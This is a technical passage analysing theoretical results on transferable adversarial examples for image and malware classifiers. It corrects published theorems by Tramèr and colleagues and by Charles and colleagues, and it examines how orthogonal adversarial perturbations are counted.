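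The attacker needs more than alignment, because the attacker perturbs the input and the feature map may turn that perturbation into a shift in a very different direction in feature space.

### Theorem 2 and its correction

Tramèr and colleagues split the change in the features into a part along $\delta_\varphi$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\varphi(x + r) - \varphi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\varphi + \beta\,\delta_\varphi^{\perp},$$

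where $\delta_\varphi^{\perp}$ has the same length as $\delta_\varphi$. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ from input to input. The quantity $-y\alpha$ measures how far the features move towards the other class, and $|\beta|$ measures how far they move sideways. If the movement is mostly towards the other class, Tramèr and colleagues call the feature map pseudo-linear in $r$.

Their Theorem 2 has two conditions. The cosine $\Delta$ must be much larger than the model's error rate, and on average the features must move far enough towards the other class:

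$$\mathbb{E}(-y\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{1 - \Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta|.$$

By the theorem, the class-mean shift then fools the model with probability above zero. The 1 on the right-hand side is the distance at which the two classes' average features would meet if there were no sideways movement. The other term accounts for sideways movement that favours the correct answer.

That term is too small because the proof assumes that the sideways part of a unit weight vector with cosine $\Delta$ is at most $1 - \Delta$. By Pythagoras, it can be as large as $\sqrt{1 - \Delta^2}$. For example, the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with the first axis, and its sideways part is 0.8, twice the assumed maximum of 0.4.

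The mistake makes the theorem false as stated, which we can show with two one-dimensional inputs. Let the inputs 1 and −1 have labels +1 and −1, and let the feature map send them to (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 0$, the outputs are 0.6 and −0.6, both correct, and $\Delta$ is 0.6. A class-mean shift of 1.5 moves the input 1 to −0.5. Suppose the feature map sends −0.5 to (−0.5, 0.75). This moves the features 1.5 towards the other class and 0.75 sideways, which just meets the theorem's condition, because $1 + (0.4/0.6) \times 0.75 = 1.5$. But the new output is $-0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3$, which is still correct. If the feature map is symmetric, so that it sends 0.5 to (0.5, −0.75), the shift doesn't fool the model on either input.

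The correct condition is

$$\mathbb{E}(-y\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{\sqrt{1 - \Delta^2}}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta|,$$

which requires a movement of 2 in this example. The proof is short if the two classes have equal weight. After the shift, the average of $y f$ is at most

$$\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta_\varphi\rVert\left[\Delta\,\bigl(1 - \mathbb{E}(-y\alpha)\bigr) + \sqrt{1 - \Delta^2}\;\mathbb{E}|\beta|\right].$$

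If the left side of the corrected condition exceeds the right, this bound is negative, and the model must get some shifted inputs wrong. For a model that was perfectly accurate before the shift, all of these errors are new. An imperfect model might have made the same errors without the shift, so its original error rate must be low enough to guarantee that some are new. That threshold depends on the lengths of the feature vectors as well as on $\Delta$, although only $\Delta$ appears in the theorem.

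### Tests on digits and malware

Tramèr and colleagues applied a shift with an $L_2$ size of 4 to the MNIST 3s and 7s. Spread evenly over an image, the shift changes each pixel by about 0.14. Some shifted images show a faint trace of another digit, but the correct label remains obvious. The last two columns of the table compare the weight on $\mathbb{E}|\beta|$ in the original and corrected conditions.

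| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy after the shift | $\Delta$ | Met the original condition? | Original weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes | 0.47 | 1.08 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No | 0.27 | 0.78 |

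Tramèr and colleagues judged the "yes" entries by the original condition. The linear model's "yes" still holds under the corrected condition because its features are the pixels themselves, so there is no sideways movement. The convolutional network's "no" also holds, since the corrected condition is stricter. The other two entries are now uncertain because the corrected condition gives sideways movement about 1.8 times as much weight for the quadratic model and 2.3 times as much for the fully connected network, and the published results don't include the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ needed to recheck them.

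The measured accuracies, which don't depend on the theorem, show that the same shift fools both models on many images. The linear model misclassifies 61% of the shifted images and the quadratic model 49%, so at least 10% of the images must fool both. At most 2.5 percentage points of that overlap can come from images that one of the models misclassified before the shift.

The convolutional network has the highest $\Delta$ and is the hardest to fool. Its last layer is well aligned with the class means, but its earlier layers don't carry the shift through to the features reliably enough. It still misclassifies 24% of the shifted images, which the theorem does not predict.

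From the quadratic model's result, Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples must transfer between every linear and every quadratic model that does well on this task. This goes too far, even apart from the error in the proof. The condition depends on $\Delta$, so one quadratic model can meet it while another with a smaller $\Delta$ doesn't. The conclusion is also about a perturbation computed from the data, so it doesn't show that an attack computed on either model would fool the other.

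For quadratic models we can work out directly when the shift succeeds. Write the model as $f(x) = x^\top A x + b$, let $\bar{x}$ be the midpoint of the two class averages, and let $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ be the covariance matrices, which record how pixels vary together within each class. The shift moves the averages but leaves the covariances alone, so the average of $y f$ after the shift is

$$2\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\right)\delta^\top A\,\bar{x} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(A(\Sigma_+ - \Sigma_-)\bigr).$$

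If both classes have the same covariances, the second term is zero and the shift works exactly as it does on a linear model. A quadratic model can withstand a larger shift only by using differences between the classes in how pixels vary together. Tramèr and colleagues trained a quadratic model on real 3s and 7s, which apparently don't differ enough in this way to protect it. But they also built an artificial dataset on which the quadratic model does rely on such a difference.

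With more than two classes, one can choose a target class for each input and shift the input along the difference between the averages of its own class and the target class. On all ten digits, Tramèr and colleagues used the sign of each pixel's difference and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. This perturbation has an $L_2$ size of up to 8.4, much larger than the one in the table.

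Class averages are much less meaningful for the DREBIN malware data, because the average of many malicious apps is unlikely to be a possible app. Tramèr and colleagues rounded each shifted feature to zero or one, so a feature changed only if the shift moved it past one half. The attack therefore switched only the features on which the two classes differ most. It changed fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features on average, but accuracy still fell from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. In a related test, switching 10 random features did not increase the neural networks' error rate.

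The class-mean shift moves every input in a class in the same direction, while a gradient attack on a nonlinear model computes a new direction for each input. Even so, the gradient perturbations within a class seem to have something in common, at least in networks whose weights are still close to their random starting values. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that, for two-layer networks of this kind, a linear boundary can separate the one-step perturbations of one class from those of the other. A linear classifier trained on the perturbations of training inputs also classified those of test inputs well.

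### When one region is convex

Charles and colleagues derive a shared adversarial direction without using class averages or a feature map. A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Suppose a classifier assigns a convex region to class $\alpha$, and correctly classifies a point $x_\alpha$ from that class and a point $x_\beta$ from the other. Then $v = x_\beta - x_\alpha$ is an adversarial direction at every correctly classified input in the region.

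To see why, think of the convex region as a room with flat walls, possibly infinitely many. Each wall is a linear inequality $w_i \cdot x + b_i \le 0$ that holds for every point in the room. The point $x_\beta$ is outside, so it breaks at least one of these inequalities, while $x_\alpha$ satisfies all of them. For the broken inequality,

$$w_i \cdot v = (w_i \cdot x_\beta + b_i) - (w_i \cdot x_\alpha + b_i) > 0.$$

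Moving any other point in class $\alpha$'s region along $v$ therefore brings it closer to that hyperplane at a constant rate until it crosses. Since $v$ depends only on the two data points, it works for every classifier that labels both correctly and gives class $\alpha$ a convex region.

The published proof states that the movement violates every inequality. This is wrong, because $v$ can run parallel to some walls or away from them, but the proof needs only one violation. Charles and colleagues also require the classifier to be continuous, which can't be what they intended, since a continuous classifier with only two possible outputs would give the same output on the whole input space. The theorem requires the region to include either all of its boundary or none of it, as the regions of their ReLU networks do.

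They also state a version for a region that isn't convex but lies inside a convex set, with everything outside that set assigned to the other class. This version needs the further condition that $x_\beta$ is outside the convex set. Otherwise the set could be the entire input space, and the theorem would cover every classifier, including one that assigns class $\beta$ only to a small disc around $x_\beta$. The theorem is false for that classifier because most lines parallel to $v$ miss the disc.

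A linear classifier has two convex regions, so $v$ works for one class and $-v$ for the other. A nonlinear classifier may have only one convex region, in which case the theorem covers only that class. For example, if class $\alpha$ occupies a disc and class $\beta$ surrounds it, every direction from a point inside the disc eventually leaves it, but most directions from a point outside miss it.

### Which ReLU networks qualify

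A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A two-layer ReLU network with $L$ hidden units computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

and outputs +1 when $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Charles and colleagues prove that the −1 region is convex if none of the output weights $v_i$ is negative. They do this by writing the +1 region as a union of half-spaces, one for each possible group of active hidden units. A quicker argument is that each hidden unit is a convex function, so along a straight line between two inputs it never rises above the straight line between its two end values. A sum of such functions with nonnegative weights has the same property. If $f$ is at or below the threshold at both ends of the line, it is also at or below it everywhere in between.

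The direction from a −1 point to a +1 point is therefore adversarial for all of these networks at every input they correctly label −1, including inputs outside the training set. For networks that output +1 only when every hidden unit is positive, the +1 region is convex instead, so the direction from a +1 point to a −1 point is adversarial for all of them at every input they correctly label +1.

Ordinary training doesn't keep the output weights nonnegative. One negative weight already removes the guarantee, and a few can break both regions into pieces. Take a network with a single input and

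$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) - 2\max(0, x - 1) - 2\max(0, -x - 1),$$

which outputs +1 when $f(x) > 0.5$. It assigns +1 to inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 and between −1.5 and −0.5, and −1 to all others. Moving right from 0 leads to a +1 input at 1, but moving right from 3, which is also a −1 input, never changes the answer.

### Transfer between linear classifiers and ReLU networks

The max-margin direction doesn't always fool a qualifying ReLU network, even one that classifies all the data correctly. Charles and colleagues give an example with positive points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a negative point at (0, −1). The max-margin boundary is the horizontal axis, so the max-margin direction is (0, 1), straight up. The network in their appendix doesn't work as printed, because its output is ¼ at both (−1, 1) and (0, −1), and no threshold can separate two points with equal outputs. Changing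 a few signs repairs it:

$$f(x) = \max\!\left(0,\; x_1 - \tfrac{1}{4}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \max\!\left(0,\; -x_1 - \tfrac{1}{4}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

with the answer +1 when $f(x) > 0$. This network outputs ¼ at both positive points and 0 at the negative one, so it labels all three correctly.

The network's −1 region is a wedge that opens upwards from the point (0, −2). Moving the negative point straight up takes it deeper into the wedge, so the network still classifies it as −1. Moving the positive points straight down doesn't change their classification either. Moving points along the max-margin direction therefore fools the linear classifier at all three points but never fools the network.

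If the negative point moves towards the positive point (1, 1), in the direction (1, 2), it reaches both boundaries halfway there, at (0.5, 0). Any further movement in that direction fools both models. The distance to (0.5, 0) is about 1.12, only 12% more than the shortest attack on the max-margin classifier.

The max-margin direction leads from the negative point to (0, 1), the nearest point of the positive class's convex hull. That point is the average of the two positive points. A linear classifier that labels both points +1 must also label their average +1, but this network labels it −1. The convexity theorem avoids this problem by using the direction toward an actual data point that the network labels +1.

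The class-mean shift fails here for the same reason, since the positive average is also (0, 1). It fails even though $\Delta$ is 1. If we treat the hidden units' outputs as features, the positive class averages (⅛, ⅛) and the negative class averages (0, 0), so the output weights (1, 1) line up perfectly with the difference. But the feature map stops the attack, because moving the negative point up doesn't change its features, and moving a positive point down moves its features away from the negative class.

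Charles and colleagues suggest that adversarial perturbations for more complex models are more likely to transfer. Their theorems are weak evidence for this, because a linear classifier is itself a qualifying ReLU network with one hidden unit: the output $\max(0, w \cdot x + b)$ is positive exactly when $w \cdot x + b$ is. A direction that fools every accurate network of this type must therefore also fool every accurate linear classifier, so fooling only the linear classifiers is a weaker requirement. Both directions also come from the data rather than from an attack on a source model. The MNIST experiment, in which attacks on neural networks fooled support vector machines better than the reverse, is more direct evidence, but the theorem doesn't apply to its networks because their output weights were unrestricted.

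### What the missing size limit costs

An adversarial direction with no limit on distance can be almost trivial. From $x_\alpha$, a full step along $x_\beta - x_\alpha$ always changes the model's answer, because it ends at $x_\beta$. If $x_\alpha$ is a picture of a 3 and $x_\beta$ is a picture of a 7, the step produces a picture of a 7, and the model's new answer is correct. The theorem is relevant to security only if the answer changes much earlier, while the image still looks like a 3, which convexity doesn't guarantee.

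Other inputs can require a much longer step. In the wedge example, an input at $(0, t)$ has to travel more than $1 + t/2$ times the length of $(1, 2)$ before the network's output changes. At $t = 100$ that is about 114, although the nearest wall is only about 25 away. Because the required distance grows with $t$, no single step length changes the output throughout the network's −1 region.

Theorem 2 requires the shift to move the features far enough, but it doesn't require the shift to be small. For a linear model, the shift has to be about half the distance between the class averages. Whether a person would notice it depends on the data. On the 3s and 7s, it was small enough to leave the digits readable.

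Results that do limit the size of the perturbation need assumptions about training. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In several settings they prove that small $L_2$ perturbations fool the trained network, even though a robust network that fits the same training data exists. This training favours the smallest weights that give every training point a confident answer. In a linear classifier, such weights also maximise the distance from the data to the boundary, but in a ReLU network they may not. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the argument to clustered data, where the same preference for small weights leads to networks that do well on new data but are not robust.

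A small perturbation that works across a whole dataset may still not transfer to another model. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers data that lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace of the input space. Under certain assumptions, moving any data point along a single direction perpendicular to that subspace can change a network's answer. Plain gradient descent changes the first layer's weights only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the part of those weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. Two networks with different starting weights would probably have unrelated directions of this kind, so there would be no particular reason to expect a perturbation along one network's direction to fool the other.

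## Counting orthogonal adversarial directions

The attacks described so far each follow a single direction, such as the gradient or the line between two class averages. But an input usually has many adversarial perturbations, and two models may share some of them even when the strongest attack on one fails against the other. Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that the regions where two models go wrong are more likely to overlap if each region extends in many dimensions. To estimate the number of dimensions, they looked for orthogonal perturbations (all at right angles to one another) of the same input that each fool the source model, then counted how many also fool the target. They required orthogonality because slight variations on one successful attack would otherwise make the count unlimited.

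### How GAAS works

Their main method, the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS), relies on the fact that a perturbation can raise the loss without following the gradient exactly. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the input, $\varepsilon$ the $L_2$ budget, and $\gamma$ the rise in loss that makes the model wrong. If the loss were linear, a perturbation $r$ would raise it by $r \cdot g$. GAAS therefore looks for as many orthogonal perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ as possible that satisfy $r \cdot g \ge \gamma$. Dividing both sides by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$ gives

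$$\frac{r}{\varepsilon} \cdot \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon \lVert g\rVert} = \alpha.$$

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, so $\alpha$ is the smallest cosine that is good enough. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the input.
2. Choose a value for $\gamma$, which fixes $\alpha$ and the largest possible number of perturbations, $k$.
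3. Construct $k$ orthogonal perturbations of length $\varepsilon$, all at the same angle to the gradient.
4. Add each one to the input and count how many the source model gets wrong.
5. Repeat with other values of $\gamma$ and keep the set with the most successes.
6. Try the successful perturbations on the target model.

The repetition is necessary because the attacker doesn't know in advance how far the loss has to rise. The attacker uses the linear approximation only to choose which perturbations to try, and counts only those that fool the actual network. This precaution is sensible because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* gives evidence that networks are usually not linear between an input and its adversarial counterpart. For images, Tramèr and colleagues also clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, although Paiton and colleagues object that the clipped perturbations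 are no longer orthogonal.

### The largest possible number

Tramèr and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives the largest number of orthogonal unit vectors that can all have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient. In an $n$-dimensional input space, this number is the smaller of $n$ and $1/\alpha^2$ rounded down.

To see why there can't be more, take $k$ such vectors $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_k$. By Pythagoras, the squared length of $g$ is the sum of its squared components along any full set of orthogonal axes. The vectors $\hat r_i$ may be only some of those axes, so

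$$\lVert g\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} (g \cdot \hat r_i)^2 \;\ge\; k\,\alpha^2 \lVert g\rVert^2,$$

and therefore $k \le 1/\alpha^2$. The gradient has a fixed squared length to divide among the perturbations, and each needs a share of at least $\alpha^2$.

An equal division reaches this limit. Suppose an image has four pixels and the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1). Brightening any one pixel is a step at 60° to the gradient, with a cosine of ½, and the four single-pixel steps are orthogonal. That makes four vectors at $\alpha = ½$, exactly the maximum. For other gradients, start with the first $k$ coordinate axes and the unit vector

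$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}(1, \dots, 1, 0, \dots, 0),$$

which has $k$ equal nonzero entries and a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of those axes. Then rotate the whole space until $z$ points along the gradient. Rotation preserves angles, so the rotated axes are still orthogonal and each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the gradient.

The more perturbations we want, the larger the angle each must make with the gradient. The angle is 60° for 4 perturbations, about 78° for 25, and about 84° for 100. Many sets are suitable, because we can rotate any one of them around the gradient without changing these angles. GAAS constructs a set using only the model's gradient, so the individual perturbations are largely arbitrary.

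Substituting $\alpha = \gamma/(\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert)$ gives a maximum of

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon^2 \lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma^2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Doubling the budget quadruples the count, and doubling the required rise in loss cuts it to a quarter. Tramèr and colleagues' informal summary has both relationships backwards, since it describes the count as proportional to $\gamma$ and inversely proportional to $\varepsilon$. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022), in *D4*, a paper on detecting AI-generated images, state the formula correctly.

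### One flat boundary

For a flat boundary we can replace the loss with a distance. Let $d$ be the distance from the input to the boundary. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ reaches it if its cosine with the normal is at least $d/\varepsilon$, so $\alpha = d/\varepsilon$ and the largest number of orthogonal perturbations that reach the boundary is

$$\left\lfloor \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{d}\right)^2 \right\rfloor.$$

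At a distance of 1 and a budget of 5, the count is 25. (When the ratio is a whole number, as here, the perturbations end exactly on the boundary, so crossing it takes a slightly larger budget.) With the same budget, the count falls to 6 at a distance of 2 and rises to 100 at a distance of 0.5. A high count therefore doesn't require a complicated boundary. A linear classifier has a high count whenever the budget is several times the margin, and the count then adds no information beyond the margin.

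The 25 perturbations span a space of 25 dimensions, but much of that space is harmless. To see which part is adversarial, let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be orthogonal perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ that each move the input at least $d$ towards the boundary. Combine them with weights $a_i$ that are not negative and not all zero. The combination moves the input at least $d\sum a_i$ towards the boundary, and its length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}$. If we rescale it to length $\varepsilon$, it moves the input by at least

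$$d\;\frac{\sum a_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}} \;\ge\; d,$$

because the sum of nonnegative numbers is never smaller than the square root of the sum of their squares. Every such combination therefore also reaches the boundary within the budget. The reverse of any of them moves the input directly away from the boundary and can't fool the classifier at any length. If two perturbations make the same angle with the normal, their difference runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't reach it either.

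So the adversarial directions form a cone around the normal, with none on the opposite side. In the example with a distance of 1 and a budget of 5, the cone includes every direction within about 78° of the normal, and the 25 orthogonal perturbations lie on its surface. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a follow-up by the same five authors and Alexey Kurakin, acknowledges that "subspace" is not strictly correct, since even the zero vector is not adversarial, and suggests "cone" instead.

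### Two flat boundaries

Now suppose there are two classifiers, each with a flat boundary at distance $d$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between their normals $w_1$ and $w_2$. Both normals have length 1 and point from the input towards the boundary. A shared perturbation must satisfy $r \cdot w_1 \ge d$ and $r \cdot w_2 \ge d$. Adding these gives $r \cdot (w_1 + w_2) \ge 2d$. The vector $w_1 + w_2$ bisects the angle between the normals and has length $2\cos(\theta/2)$, so every shared perturbation moves the input at least $d/\cos(\theta/2)$ along the bisector. Lemma 1, with the bisector in place of the gradient, then limits the number of orthogonal shared perturbations to

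$$\left\lfloor \left(\frac{\varepsilon \cos(\theta/2)}{d}\right)^2 \right\rfloor.$$

We can reach this limit by constructing the set around the bisector and keeping every perturbation perpendicular to $w_1 - w_2$, so that each has the same inner product with $w_1$ and $w_2$. This requires one spare dimension, which images have.

When the two margins are equal, $d/\cos(\theta/2)$ is also the length of the smallest shared perturbation. Whether or not the margins are equal, if the smallest shared perturbation has length $D$, every other shared perturbation moves the input at least $D$ in the direction of the smallest one, so the largest number of orthogonal shared perturbations is $(\varepsilon/D)^2$ rounded down.

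An attacker who has only the first model can't use the bisector. GAAS would give this attacker $k$ perturbations that each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with $w_1$. Their average is $\varepsilon w_1/\sqrt{k}$, so on average they move the input $\varepsilon\cos\theta/\sqrt{k}$ towards the second boundary. They can all reach it only if this average is at least $d$, so $k$ can be at most $(\varepsilon\cos\theta/d)^2$ for angles below 90°. The table compares the two limits for $d = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 5$.

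| Angle between the normals | Most orthogonal perturbations that fool both models | Largest GAAS set from the first model that can transfer completely |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 25 | 25 |
| 30° | 23 | 18 |
| 60° | 18 | 6 |
| 90° | 12 | 0 |
| 120° | 6 | 0 |

Two linear classifiers with perpendicular normals can thus share 12 orthogonal perturbations, almost half of the 25 that each has alone, even though an attack along either normal never affects the other model. Sharing many perturbations is therefore poor evidence that two models are alike, as is sharing a single short one. Constructing a set of perturbations on one model and counting how many transfer to the other is more informative.

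Hooda and colleagues base a defence on perpendicular normals. They split an image's frequencies among several detectors. Because no two detectors use the same frequencies, their gradients are perpendicular. In one version, an image counts as fake if any detector flags it, so an attacker has to fool them all. They prove that $m$ similar detectors reduce the maximum number of orthogonal perturbations by a factor of $m$. With two detectors, the maximum falls from 25 to 12, as in the table.

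### Results on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues ran GAAS on MNIST with an $L_2$ budget of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. They tested two pairs of models. One pair was fully connected, with two hidden layers in the source and four in the target. The other was a pair of convolutional networks with different designs. The table also gives the transfer rate when GAAS produces a single perturbation, which in that case follows the gradient.

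| Networks | Transfer rate of a single perturbation | Average number that fool the source | Average number that also fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

For the most vulnerable input, GAAS found more than 200 orthogonal perturbations that fooled the fully connected source network.

A flat boundary could produce numbers like these. At a distance of 0.75 it would allow 44 orthogonal perturbations, at 1.28 it would allow 15, and at 0.35 just over 200. The convolutional source's count could be lower simply because its boundary is 1.7 times as far away. The averages also depend heavily on inputs close to the boundary, because the count grows with the inverse square of the distance. If half the inputs were at a distance of 0.5 and half at 2, the average count would be 53, but an input at the average distance of 1.25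 would have only 16.

Most of the single perturbations transfer, but only about 56% of the orthogonal ones do for the fully connected networks (24.87 out of 44.28), and about 15% for the convolutional networks. We should expect this drop, because a single perturbation moves the full allowed distance along the gradient, while each member of a set of 44 moves only about 15% as far in that direction. If the source's boundary is roughly flat, many members of the largest successful set barely cross it, so they fail to transfer when the target's boundary is slightly further out.

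The transfer of so many orthogonal perturbations between the fully connected networks is still good evidence that the two networks' gradients point in similar directions. In 784 dimensions, the cosine between unrelated directions is usually around 1/28, so if the target had a flat boundary with an unrelated normal, a perturbation of length 5 would typically move an image only about 0.18 towards or away from it. Few perturbations would then reach the boundary unless it were extremely close. The boundary must be fairly close to the image in any case, because 25 orthogonal perturbations can all cross a flat boundary only if it lies within a distance of 1. Tramèr and colleagues also inferred from the transferred perturbations that the two models' boundaries must be close together, and then measured the distance between them directly.

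The evidence from the convolutional networks is much weaker. An average of 2.24 transferred perturbations is compatible with a flat target boundary at a distance of more than 3, and the figure comes from one pair of networks. The often-repeated result that transferable adversarial examples occupy about 25 dimensions therefore rests on one pair of fully connected networks at one perturbation budget.

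### Random samples from the span

To check what lies between the orthogonal perturbations, Tramèr and colleagues drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space they span. For the fully connected networks, these fooled the source model 99% of the time and the target model 89% of the time. For the convolutional networks, the rates were 80% and 63%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the orthogonal perturbations span a dense space of adversarial inputs.

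How much this shows depends on the signs of the random weights, which the paper doesn't specify. If positive and negative weights were equally likely, every perturbation would be as likely to appear as its reverse. A flat boundary would then limit the success rate to 50%, because at most one of each pair can cross it. The rate would be much lower if GAAS found the largest possible set of $k$ perturbations, because a sample would then need a cosine of at least $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the gradient. In a span with dozens of dimensions, only about 16% of samples drawn uniformly from all directions meet that condition.

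All four reported rates exceed 50%, so either the weights were mostly positive or the boundaries are far from flat. The networks distinguish ten digits, so an input could have a boundary with one digit on one side and a boundary with another digit on the opposite side. But positive weights would explain the results more simply. A positively weighted sum of the perturbations keeps their components along the gradient and cancels much of their components orthogonal to it. With 44 perturbations and weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the sum has a cosine of about 0.87 with the gradient, compared with 0.15 for each perturbation alone.

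Such samples would be little more than slightly inaccurate gradient attacks. The reported rates fit this interpretation, since the target's error rates on the random samples (89% and 63%) are just below the transfer rates of a single gradient-aligned perturbation (94% and 69%). High success rates for such samples would show that the middle of the cone is adversarial, but would provide little evidence about its edges or the rest of the span.

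### Other ways to find orthogonal perturbations

Tramèr and colleagues tried two other methods on the fully connected networks, both of which find one perturbation at a time and then require the next to be orthogonal to it. One uses a second-order approximation of the loss, which includes its curvature as well as its slope:

$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert \le \varepsilon} \; g \cdot r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r,$$

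where the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the class scores are zero wherever they exist, so they gave the source network a smooth activation function instead. Even then the entries of $H$ were small, and the best perturbation almost coincided with the gradient. It transferred 95% of the time, but the best perturbation orthogonal to it didn't fool even the source. The method found an average of 1.00 perturbations on the source, of which 0.95 transferred.

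This count is low because the search always takes the strongest remaining attack. The first perturbation lies almost entirely along the gradient, so any perturbation orthogonal to it has almost no gradient component. On a flat boundary, such a search would stop after one perturbation even where 25 are possible. GAAS finds more because it chooses perturbations that are all equally weak.

The convex-optimisation method builds on *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016). ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so an attacker who stays in the linear region around the input can use convex optimisation to find a perturbation within the budget that raises the second-highest class score above the highest. Tramèr and colleagues solved this problem repeatedly, requiring each new perturbation to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, until no solution was left.

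The method found a first adversarial perturbation for 93% of the test inputs and an average of 2.58 orthogonal ones per input, with a maximum of 47. Only 0.45 per input transferred on average, and none transferred for 70% of the inputs. A single perturbation transferred 17% of the time, compared with 95% for the fast gradient method. One likely reason is that the search can't leave the linear region, so its perturbations may stop just past the source's boundary, as the smallest perturbations did in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment. The search found no adversarial perturbation for any input tested on the network with four hidden layers, apparently because that network's linear regions were too small to contain one. The fast gradient method always succeeded on that network at the same budget.

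Tramèr and colleagues also state that every perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in the span of these solutions is adversarial, because the network is linear in the region. But linearity only guarantees that any weighted average of the solutions is adversarial. Reversing a solution lowers the second-highest score relative to the highest, so the reversed perturbation may not be adversarial unless a third class gets the highest score.

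For DREBIN's on-or-off features, Tramèr and colleagues replaced rotated vectors with separate groups of features. They ranked the 1,000 features by how strongly each affects the network's output, then distributed the top ones among several groups. Each feature went to the group with the lowest total effect so far among those with fewer than 10 features. Each perturbation switches all the features in one group. The groups share no features, so the perturbations are orthogonal.

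At least one perturbation succeeded for 89% of the apps. On average, 42 succeeded on the source network and 22 of these also fooled the target, a similar share to the fully connected networks on MNIST. Switching features at random had no such effect, so the choice of features matters. But 42 groups of 10 would cover 420 of the 1,000 features, so the networks' weaknesses involve more than a handful of them. Tramèr and colleagues did not check that the altered malicious apps would still be malicious, so some of the 42 may not be usable attacks.

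### Counting under an $L_\infty$ budget

Tramèr and colleagues left open how to construct the largest set when the budget limits the change to each pixel. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* gives a construction. One simple approach would be to divide the pixels into $k$ groups and let each perturbation change only one group, but each perturbation would then have only about $1/k$ of the effect of a full fast gradient step. The better approach changes every pixel by the full budget and sends some of them the wrong way. For $k = 4$, it divides the pixels at random into blocks of four and uses these patterns:

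| Perturbation | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | + | + | + | − |
| Second | + | + | − | + |
| Third | + | − | + | + |
| Fourth | − | + | + | + |

A plus means the pixel moves in the direction that raises the loss, and a minus means it moves the other way. Any two rows agree in two places and disagree in two, so the perturbations are orthogonal. In each row, three quarters of the pixels push the loss up and one quarter push it down, which leaves half the effect of the full step on average. Larger patterns of this kind, called regular Hadamard matrices, give $k$ perturbations with $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the effect. With 100 perturbations, each one moves 55% of the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and 45% the other way. The paper proves that $k$ orthogonal perturbations that change every pixel by the full budget cannot all agree more closely with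 the signs of the gradient than these do.

The paper applies this construction to 500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, trying at most 100 perturbations on each. An ordinary network had more than 50 orthogonal adversarial perturbations for 30% of the photographs. A second network of the same design had adversarial examples in its training data. At the two larger budgets, it had no such perturbations for about 80% of the photographs, but at least 90 for most of the others.

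The second network was still vulnerable, despite the zeros. A one-step attack at the largest budget produced an error rate of 26.6%, but taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised this to 64.8%. Training had made the gradient at the original photograph misleading, so GAAS, which arranges all its perturbations around that gradient, found none that worked. A GAAS count is therefore a lower bound on the number of orthogonal adversarial perturbations, and the bound can be very loose when the gradient is a poor guide to the boundary.

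Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, used the $L_\infty$ version to evaluate a defence. They trained five networks together on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for similar gradients, then treated their combined output as one classifier. At all three budgets they tested, this ensemble had fewer orthogonal adversarial perturbations than one trained without the penalty.

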